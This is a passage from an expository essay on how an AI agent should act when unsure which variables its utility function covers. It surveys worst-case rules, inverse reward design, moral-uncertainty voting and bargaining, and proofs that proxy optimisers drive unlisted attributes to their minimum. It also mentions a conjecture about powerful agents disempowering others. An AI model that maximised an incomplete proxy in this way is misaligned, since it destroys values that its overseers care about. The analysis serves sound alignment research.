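| Smooth minimum, k = 0.01 | 19 | 23.8 | B |
| Smooth minimum, k = 0.1 | 19 | 9.6 | A |
| Average over the worst half | 19 | 12.3 | A |
| Minimum | 19 | −1 | A |

*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available. The *regret* of option a under candidate i is

Rᵢ(a) = (best available score on Uᵢ) − Uᵢ(a),

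and the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the lost variable is necessary, choosing B costs 20 points, and if it isn't, choosing A costs 20 points, so the agent is indifferent. If each linear variable in B stood at 21 instead of 20, it would choose B, and at 19 it would choose A (own calculation). Unlike the minimum, this rule counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) applies minimax regret to AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour or the comparisons they make. The data usually fit many *reward functions*, which are the utility functions that such systems maximise. Most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the largest loss over all the functions that fit. For planning, this loss is the regret.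 They use a worst-case rule because they assume no probability distribution over the functions. Designers can also use the size of the remaining loss to judge whether they need more data.

A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. For example, the agent chooses A over the version of B with linear variables at 19. If we add an option D that scores 60 if the lost variable isn't necessary and −100 if it is, the largest regrets become 41 for A, 23 for B and 119 for D, so the agent switches from A to B (own calculation).

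Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the minimum but leave out improbable hypotheses. Their hypotheses are models of how the world works, not utility functions. The agent takes the most probable models until their total credence exceeds β, and chooses the policy π for which

min over models ν in this group of V_ν(π)

is highest, where V_ν(π) is the expected reward of π under model ν. When a mentor seems likely to do much better than this pessimistic estimate, the agent may let the mentor choose.

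Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask. They also prove that for any event in a broad class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not need to describe the event in advance. However, both results assume that the true model is among the hypotheses, and the exact calculation is intractable.

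In the comparison of A and B, suppose the agent treats "the lost variable is necessary" as one hypothesis with credence 1/3 and its denial as another. If β is below 2/3, the agent ignores the danger and scores B at 39. If β is 2/3 or more, it scores B at −1 (own calculation). So a slight change in β can move the rule from no caution to complete caution.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding a constant to one candidate never changes which option ranks highest under a mixture, but it can change which ranks highest under the minimum. With the ministry's two candidates, building over the nesting ground scores 10 on u and 0 on v, and sparing it scores 0 on u and 20 on v, so both options have a minimum of 0. If we add 5 to every score on v, the minimum for building rises to 5 and the ministry builds. If we add 5 to every score on u instead, the minimum for sparing rises to 5 and the ministry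 spares the ground (own calculation).

A worst-case rule therefore needs a *baseline*, a reference outcome that every candidate function scores as zero. The choice of baseline can change the decision. If building is the baseline, sparing the ground scores −10 on u and 20 on v, so its minimum is −10 and the ministry builds. If sparing is the baseline, building has a minimum of −20 and the ministry spares the ground (own calculation). The baseline option wins unless some other option beats it on every candidate. Favouring the baseline in this way is reasonable if it is known to be safe, but not if it only reflects how somebody happened to record the variables.

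Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) raised this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* and tested three baselines for a robot. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the baseline is the average features of its training runs, the robot tries to produce similar results again. The third baseline depends on how much reward each candidate reward function makes available over all possible paths. The training average worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test worlds.

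### Inverse reward design

The paper's goal was to make a robot treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In the example, the designer, Alice, expects her robot to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that sends it quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the function gives the robot no useful guidance when it later meets some.

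The paper assumes that a reward function is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Designers are more likely to write down a function if it leads to good behaviour in the training world, as judged by what they really want. If φ is the average amount of each feature that the robot produces there when it follows the written function, the robot's credence in w after reading that function is proportional to

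P(w) × e^(β w·φ) ÷ Z(w).

P(w) is the agent's initial credence in w, and β here measures how good the agent thinks the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) corrects for how well other reward functions the designer could have written would have done according to w.

If the training world contains no lava, the weight on lava multiplies zero and drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns something about dirt and grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was before. It can thus identify the features Alice never tested, but how likely lava is to matter still depends entirely on P(w).

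With linear rewards, averaging over these credences would not make the robot careful, because only the average weight for lava would count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several sets of weights and have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The robot can find the worst set for the whole path or separately for each step. Suppose one set scores two steps 3 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 3. The whole path is worth 2 under both sets, but adding up the worst score at each step gives −2 (own calculation). The step-by-step method was more reliable in their tests. They suggest this is because it needs only one sampled set to give a low score to each type of terrain, whereas the whole-path method needs a single set that gives low scores to all of them.

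The experiment used grid worlds called Lavaland. The training world was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test world. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava. In two versions, the robot could recognise each type of terrain directly. One of these tested for side effects, and the other tested whether faulty sensors could mislead the robot, since lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another. In two harder versions, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no built-in lava detector.

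The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took its reward function literally. It did nearly as well when working directly from the raw measurements as it did in the simple versions. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

These were small, artificial worlds in which the unfamiliar thing was always bad. The researchers pointed out that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They thought the next step should be for the robot to ask the designer about features it was unsure of.

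Later work has kept the basic idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) no longer requires rewards to be linear and assumes only that the robot has a prior over possible reward functions and can approximately update it. For planning, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists taking the worst case by state or by path, and comparing with baseline features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from an unknown true reward and a proxy that only approximates it.

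*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test much like Lavaland. The reward of every tile on a small grid is known except one, for which the agent's prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After learning from demonstrations, the agent values the route through the unknown tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it goes through the tile if it uses average rewards. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the value of the route through the tile falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around. If the value of the route around the tile hardly changes, the agent switches routes when it subtracts about one standard deviation (own calculation).

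This rule has a severe form of the pot-of-gold problem. Suppose an option scores 0 with credence 0.9 and 100 with credence 0.1. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, so its value under the rule is −50 (own calculation). The agent would therefore choose an option that scores 0 for certain, although no candidate utility function prefers it. The minimum rule would at least rank the two equally.

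### Keeping the features that go with success

Armstrong proposed a form of caution meant to distinguish good surprises from bad ones. He imagines an AI that has to cure cancer. It has seen surgeons cut out growths and received a score for each operation, based roughly on how few cancer cells remained. It can now cut out the growth with a scalpel, remove it more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

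The scalpel is safe because the AI is only imitating the surgeons, but the AI can't do much better than they did. The laser and the acid could both score higher, but neither resembles anything in the training examples, so a rule that avoids everything unfamiliar would reject both.

The AI can do better by looking at what else happened after successful operations. The patients tended to survive, live for some years, pay more taxes and thank the surgeon. The AI then maximises its score while keeping the distribution of these features close to what it was after past successes. Laser surgery largely preserves these features, while acid destroys nearly all of them.

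Some of the features are bad, however. Successful patients also developed dementia more often, because they lived longer, and an AI that preserved every feature would not try to reduce the risk of dementia. It might even cause some pain on purpose. Armstrong would have the AI ask people which features it may ignore or improve. It would then improve the good ones only until the other features that usually occur with them began to disappear. For example, it would reduce pain but stop before the patient was permanently drugged, because people without pain normally also have other signs of a good life, which a permanently drugged patient would lack.

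The AI still needs a rule for weighing changes in the features against a higher score. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scalpel removes 80 per cent of the cancer and changes no features, the laser removes 95 per cent with a change of 0.1, and the acid removes 100 per cent with a change of 0.9. If each unit of change subtracts λ points from the score, the laser is best when λ is between 6.25 and 150. If the laser changed the features by 0.5, the range would shrink to 12.5 to 30 (own calculation). Armstrong thinks that people could calibrate this kind of limit more easily than an abstract level of caution, and that the AI could relax it gradually as it received feedback.

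### How much caution

In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong argues that there is no principled way to set the parameter of a cautious rule. One of his examples is the *quantiliser*, an agent that ranks its possible actions by a proxy utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q. When q is close to 0, it maximises the proxy, and when q is close to 1, it acts at random. Some value in between is probably better than either extreme, but nobody knows which.

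He imagines two possible curves for how true utility depends on q. On one, utility collapses when q falls below a critical value. On the other, the agent does well only when q is below that same value, and q can fall much further before anything goes wrong. No single setting of q is good on both curves, and designers who can't define the true utility function can't find out which curve is correct.

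Pessimism has the same problem, and Armstrong thinks its parameter is even harder to interpret. He asks what an AI should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Leaving the button alone is cautious if pressing it would start a launch, but disastrous if pressing it would cancel one.

There is also some evidence that too much pessimism does harm. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible result at every step did more harm than good. In a post introducing their own design, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act and would be less likely to outperform a human. He was not sure how useful a very pessimistic agent would be.

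## Favourite theories, votes and bargains

Averages and worst-case rules both compare scores from different candidate utility functions, so they need a common scale. Several rules for moral uncertainty do not need one, because they use only the agent's credences and what each hypothesis, taken by itself, implies about the options.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare such rules using the case of Kira, who is ordering dinner. Most of her doubt is about whose welfare counts, so her hypotheses are largely about which variables matter. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

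| Hypothesis | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 0.4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate welfare matters too | 0.3 | wrong | right | wrong |
| All animal welfare matters | 0.1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 0.2 | wrong | right | right |

### Following the most probable hypothesis

Under *My Favourite Theory*, an agent should do something permitted by the theory they find most credible. On this view, Kira should eat the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent confident that this is wrong.

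Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that following one's favourite theory gives consistent choices over time without comparing value between theories. In their view, its main rivals either need such comparisons or lead to the moral equivalent of a money pump, a series of choices that brings an agent back to where it started but worse off.

The usual objection is that the rule ignores the stakes. If only human welfare matters, Kira's choice affects little more than her own pleasure, but under the other hypotheses, choosing some of the dishes is seriously wrong. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this objection requires an exchange rate between theories, and like Broome he doubts that a correct one exists. His reply does not help when the candidate utility functions share a unit, as they do in Armstrong's mixture.

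A second objection is that the answer depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite theory, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent.

This problem is extreme for hypotheses about sets of variables. Suppose there are ten candidate variables, each with an independent 0.4 chance of mattering. The expected number that matter is four, and any particular set of four has a probability of 0.12 per cent. But the most probable set is the empty one, at 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent would act as if no variable on the list mattered, even though it is 99.4 per cent sure that at least one does. If each variable had a 0.6 chance of mattering instead, the most probable set would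 be the full list. Grouping the sets by size makes "exactly four matter" the favourite, at 25 per cent, but the agent still would not know which four to protect (own calculation).

Gustafsson and Torpman suggested counting two theories as one if the agent is certain it will never face a choice on which they disagree. Under this rule, all 1,024 sets stay separate if the agent might face choices that distinguish them. MacAskill offered a similar counterexample, in which an agent is almost certain that benefits to the worse off count for more but is unsure how much more. Its credence is split among many versions of this view, so plain utilitarianism becomes the favourite.

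Gustafsson answers that if those versions belong together, there must be a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. But for sets of variables, the natural grouping changes with the decision. In the earlier choice between outcomes A and B, all 36 candidate functions had equal credence, so the simple form of the rule permits either outcome. If the agent instead groups the functions by whether the lost variable is necessary, the group in which it is not necessary has a credence of 2/3, and the rule requires the agent to choose B.

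*My Favourite Option* avoids the grouping problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. For Kira this is the linguine, with a probability of 0.5. But the result depends on how the agent divides its decisions. Suppose the agent can destroy any of the ten variables for a trivial saving. If it decides on each variable separately, it destroys all ten, because each act has a 0.6 probability of being right. If it had to destroy all ten or none, it would destroy none, because destroying all ten has only a 0.006 probability of being right (own calculation).

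### Worse on every theory

Gustafsson later gave up My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option is worth 5 according to the theory that gained support and 1 according to the other. The safe option is worth 4 according to both.

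My Favourite Theory selects the risky option whichever theory gains support. If the first theory is true, the argument will favour it with probability 0.6, so by that theory's standard the plan has an expected value of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The figure is the same on the second theory. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on both theories, so the agent knows in advance that its plan is worse whichever theory is true. Gustafsson's argument works for any shift in credence below 0.25 and requires no comparison of value between theories. He extends it to My Favourite Option, variance normalisation and the Borda rule, a voting method.

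A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem. The agent would take the risky option after support for the first theory only if a unit on the second were worth less than half a unit on the first, and after support for the second only if it were worth more than two units on the first (own calculation). No single rate satisfies both conditions. This is a strong reason to use some fixed rate, even if the choice of rate is partly arbitrary.

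### Counting ranks

Voting rules let every hypothesis influence the decision. A *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, so the best of four gets three points and the worst gets none. The agent multiplies the points from each hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis and adds them up. As Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, MacAskill proposed this method for cases in which the agent cannot measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale or compare it across theories.

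The count is sensitive to which options are listed. The ministry had credence 0.7 in a function that favours building over the nesting ground and 0.3 in one that favours sparing it. With only these options, building wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If the ministry also lists two inferior plans, which spare the ground but delay the airport by one year or by two, the first function ranks building first, then prompt sparing, then the delays. The second ranks prompt sparing first, then the delays, then building. Building scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while prompt sparing scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 and wins (own calculation). Listing the delays reverses the decision, even though both functions rank them below prompt sparing. The agent could give similar options less weight, but it would then need the same kind of weights over options that made normalisation difficult.

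The vote count also leaves out how much better one outcome is than the other under each utility function. Outcome B beats outcome A by 2/3 to 1/3, and would still do so if B scored minus a million when the lost variable was necessary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider voting inappropriate for theories that already assign meaningful numbers to options, and candidate utility functions assign such numbers.

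### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a richer kind of vote in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain, form alliances and trade votes on one question for votes on another. The agent then does what the parliament decides.

Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Under majority voting, delegates for one theory could ignore the rest if they made up 51 per cent of the total. Under proportional chances voting, even a small group affects the odds, so a large group has a reason to seek its agreement.

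A lottery could still pick an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, the agent can stipulate that they don't notice the trick, as real politicians soon would.

They expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry, because sixty of her hundred delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, ten strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly opposes the curry. But this is an informal judgement, and the result depends on what the delegates can trade. If dinner is the only item on the agenda, the 40 delegates for human welfare may have little reason to give up the pie. If the 20 anti-pork delegates, who accept both other dishes, then support the curry as a favour to the ten who oppose clams, the pie wins with 40 votes against 30 for each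 alternative (own calculation). The delegates thought their votes only changed each dish's odds of being chosen, so they had no reason to avoid splitting the vote against the pie.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose option P scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, Q scores the reverse, and R scores 5 on both. Whatever the weights, either P or Q has a weighted average of at least 5.5, so the sum never selects R. They find it intuitive that R could be better if P and Q are each barely acceptable on one of the theories.

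Their own voting method would not lead to R if the delegates value a lottery at its expected score. With equal credences, voting for P and Q gives each side an expected 5.5, which is better than R's 5. At any other credences, the two sides' expected scores add up to 11, so at least one side expects more than 5 and would refuse R (own calculation). The delegates would agree to this compromise only if they were averse to the risk in the vote itself.

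A parliament's decisions also depend on which questions it considers together. If it settles one narrow question at a time, it can make cyclical choices, as narrow normalisation can, or a series of choices that is worse than another available series according to every theory. Considering a whole lifetime of choices at once would avoid this, but the agent could not work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide which questions to group, which is workable, although the ten-variable example shows how much can depend on the grouping.

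### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining exact by adapting a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which assigns each theory the score it would get if there were no agreement. With uᵢ for an option's score on theory i, dᵢ for the disagreement score and pᵢ for the credence, the agent maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

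It considers only options that leave no theory below its disagreement score.

The logarithm of the product is the credence-weighted sum of log(uᵢ − dᵢ), so the rule resembles expected choiceworthiness with diminishing returns on each theory's gain. Doubling all of one theory's scores multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the theories don't need a common unit. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

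The product explains why an agent might divide a resource even when value is linear. Suppose one hypothesis values only x and has credence p, while the other values only y. If x gets a share s of the resource and disagreement leaves both with nothing, the agent maximises

p·log s + (1 − p)·log(1 − s).

The derivative is p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s = p. Each hypothesis therefore gets a share equal to its credence, even when there are more than two hypotheses (own calculation). Ignoring the time spent crossing, Armstrong's robot would spend about 501 of every thousand turns in the left square instead of staying there forever.

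Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives x per cent to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8x, so she maximises the weighted sum by giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would have her divide the money 60 to 40, matching her credences. Many people find such a split natural, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears to follow a similar principle, as the paper notes.

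*Moral Marketplace Theory* treats each theory as a bargainer who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the outcome if every bargainer spends its own share as it likes. Bargainers depart from this only when a trade benefits both sides.

Such trades can prevent waste. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. Without a trade, half of her money would go to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Protecting children from malaria is good on both theories, so a trade would put all the money into bed nets. The mixture gives the same answer, because the value of extra births cancels out.

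### Where the bargain starts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points and find none clearly correct. One gives every theory its lowest available score. Another is the expected result of picking a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and letting it decide. A third is some outside reference, such as doing nothing.

The choice of starting score can decide the result. In the earlier example with a budget of 20 units, x certainly mattered, while y had a 0.25 chance of mattering and counted double if it did. If each hypothesis starts from its lowest available score, x gets 15 units and y gets 5. If both start from zero, their score with the budget unspent, x gets all 20. The hypothesis that both variables matter already gains a lot from x, so the bargain gives little weight to raising its score further (own calculation).

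Even an option that nobody would choose can change the starting point. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Abdullah is awarding a grant and splits his credence between a theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
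| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal and each theory starts from its lowest score. Without the rat proposal, the starting points are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product. Adding the proposal lowers the first starting point to −50, and cash transfers then have the highest product (own calculation). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this change by using only the Pareto optimal options to set the lowest scores. They note that the same remedy can be used for normalisation.

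The bargain also limits the influence of large stakes. In the 20-unit budget, it gives y 5 units even if one unit of y might be worth a thousand units of x, whereas a mixture would then give y all 20. But this also prevents the agent from responding to real differences in stakes between candidates measured in the same unit.

The protection is also incomplete. Suppose two theories disagree about two options, and each option scores 1 on the theory that favours it and 0 on the other. If the less credible theory has credence 0.01 and a disagreement score of 0, the bargain settles entirely on its favoured option once the other theory's disagreement score falls below −99 (own calculation). Disagreement is then so bad according to the more credible theory that almost any agreement would be better. "Doing nothing" could be such a disagreement point if inaction were a catastrophe according to the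 more credible theory.

### Lotteries and separate decisions

Many important choices cannot be split between options. When there are only two options and each theory starts from its lower score, the Nash solution is to choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the total credence in the theories that prefer it. In the comparison of A and B, the agent would choose B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. If the variable lost in B were the existence of conscious minds, the agent would be accepting a 2/3 chance of losing them.

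Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious drawback. When value is linear, the product is the same whether a donation is divided or the whole of it is allocated by lot. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to draw lots. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor under whose theories a sure donation is at least as good as a lottery with the same average. If it is strictly better, the product is higher for the split. But value then has diminishing returns under those theories, so a split may also maximise expected choiceworthiness.

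The bargain can also change when the agent combines its decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can give money to the homeless or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between two theories. The first cares mostly about the donation and slightly prefers killing one to letting two die, while the second cares mostly about not killing and slightly prefers giving to the homeless.

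The best bargain is a coin toss on each decision if the two are considered separately, but if they are considered together it is to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. Each theory's preferred option is then chosen on the question it ranks as more important. Using Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's figures, this bargain scores 9 on both theories, while the two coin tosses average 0 on both (own calculation). A weighted sum with a fixed scale recommends the same options whether the decisions are considered separately or together, provided the theories treat the two questions as separable.

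Bargaining and a weighted sum often select the same option when there is a good compromise. Suppose the first option scores 1 and 0 on two theories, the second scores 0.7 on both, and the third scores 0 and 1. On this scale, both methods select the second option when credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.8, the weighted sum selects the first option, while the bargain chooses the first option with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 (own calculation).

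Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, and that the best argument for bargaining is its resistance to fanaticism. The case against bargaining is stronger for candidate variables, because a common unit is often available and bargaining ignores it.

### Leaving some comparisons undecided

All these rules are meant to give a decision in every case. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should sometimes be unsure which outcome is better. He starts from *impossibility theorems*, proofs that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy every principle on a list of plausible ones.

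One of his examples, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, begins with a population A of very happy people. Making them happier still and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living produces a population A+, which does not seem worse than A. Population B is the same size as A+, and everyone in it has the same welfare, only slightly above that of the added people. If enough people were added, B seems at least as good as A+. Population Z is the same size as B and everyone in it is slightly better off, so Z is better than B. But lives in Z are still barely worth living, so A seems at least as good as Z.

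These four judgements form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy all of them. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that simply rejects one, given how much people disagree about which to reject. He also argues that the theorems still apply to parliaments, smooth minimums and exchange rates between values.

One alternative is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared. At least two of the four comparisons must stay open, because if only one did, the other three would determine it. Another alternative is to assign each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more.

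The agent still has to decide what to do, and Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or investigate further, though he considers none of these ideal. If the agent has probabilities for which option is best, it could take the most likely one when that option's lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. In the choice between A and B, B leads by 2/3 to 1/3, a margin of 1/3, so the agent would ask if the required margin were larger.

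Like My Favourite Option, this rule never selects an option that is second best on every hypothesis, because such an option has no chance of being best. It would therefore never select the drug that Jackson's physician should prescribe. Under a better version, the agent would ask for help when the stakes are high as well as when the probabilities are close, but this would require a way to measure the stakes.

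Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Even if he is right, an agent with a fixed mixture of utility functions might not count as having uncertain objectives, because averaging turns many possible rankings into one definite ranking. Human supervision is only a partial solution because, as Eckersley points out, people's answers to a series of comparisons can contain the same contradictions.

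## Variables missing from the list

All the rules described so far start from a list of candidate variables. If a variable is missing from the list, no candidate utility function depends on it, so a change in it doesn't affect the mixture, the minimum of the candidates, their votes or a bargain between them. The agent treats the missing variable as worthless, however uncertain it is about the listed ones.

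### A budget with one variable left out

In the earlier budget example, the agent divided 20 units between x, which certainly mattered, and y, which might count double. A commenter on Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) uses similar figures for an agent that has never thought of y. True utility is x + 2y, and both variables draw on the same 20 units. The agent has only seen y at 10, so it has had no chance to notice that y matters, and it maximises x.

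| x | y | Proxy (x) | True utility (x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 18 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Eight units are idle at the start, and the agent gains one point of true utility for each one it puts to use. After that, each further unit of x requires giving up a unit of y, and true utility falls by one point. Once x passes 18, the agent is worse off than at the start (own calculation). The proxy rises steadily throughout, so it does not show when true utility begins to fall.

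If value is linear, maximizing the mixture allocates nothing to y when the probability that y matters is too low, even if y is on the list. With diminishing returns, y would receive a share of the budget, but only if it is listed.

Diminishing returns make the omission more harmful. If true utility is √x + 2√y, it rises from 7.7 to 9.5 and then falls to 4.5, 42 per cent below where it started. In the linear case, the final loss is 9 per cent (own calculation).

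The commenter adds that knowing that something was missing would not help much. Suppose the agent knows that true utility is linear, that exactly one variable is missing, and that the two variables share their resources. It still can't tell when to stop raising x. If there were no idle units at the start, it should not raise x at all. If resources were unlimited, or if y were worth less than x, it should never stop.

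### Why an optimiser drains what it does not list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world consists of L attributes, each with a lower limit, and a person's utility rises with each attribute. A cost function also rises with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot behaves.

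The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The paper notes that this need not be bad, because the omitted attributes might matter very little. Its main theorem gives conditions under which it must be bad. The theorem assumes that for every level of utility u, the set of affordable states with utility of at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either unaffordable or worse than u. (The condition ignores the attributes' lower limits.) Then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, the robot will eventually push true utility down to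 u or below, provided that the attribute's lower limit is low enough. If the sets are not all compact, there is no such guarantee.

The linear budget does not meet the condition, because a proxy that listed only y would be harmless. An agent that maximised y would end with 20 units and a true utility of 40, the best possible. Compactness is more likely when returns diminish or costs rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. They show that the sets are compact if utility and cost are both sums with one term per attribute, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and the cost of an extra unit never becomes negligible.

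"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy utility function they give the system includes only the first two because these are easier to measure. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system maximises the sum of the first two, each of them rises to 7.1, the other two fall to zero and true utility is 14.1 (own calculation).

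### Remedies that need the full list

The simplest remedy in the paper is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. A gain on the proxy is then a gain in true utility, if the proxy is correct for the attributes it contains. In the 20-unit example, y would stay at 10 and the robot would stop at a true utility of 30, which is less than the possible 40 but better than the starting point. It is hard, however, to make a robot avoid changing a large set of attributes that nobody has written down.

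A person could also step in at regular intervals to change the proxy or switch the robot off. That is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person can react. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. Then, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small changes are certain to improve true utility. The person can keep updating the proxy as the sensitivities change, as long as the robot works slowly enough.

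Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all other attributes fixed, the world converges to the best feasible state.

These results help a designer who knows what matters but cannot write all of it into one objective. They do not help the ministry with the burial ground, because somebody choosing the most sensitive attributes must already know that burial grounds are among the attributes and roughly how much they matter.

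### Does the theorem describe the real danger?

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Sven Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. One objection is that it is too weak, because the theorem shows only that maximising the proxy would do harm if the lower limits were low enough, and they may not be.

In one example, someone cares equally about happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and the possible states must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing a proxy that includes only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if the person starts with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly, from 4, if they start with 2 units of each.

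He also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Suppose we squeeze true utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of outcomes. The best and worst states stay the same, and maximising happiness still leads to the same corner, so the proxy can be harmful even though compactness fails.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing.

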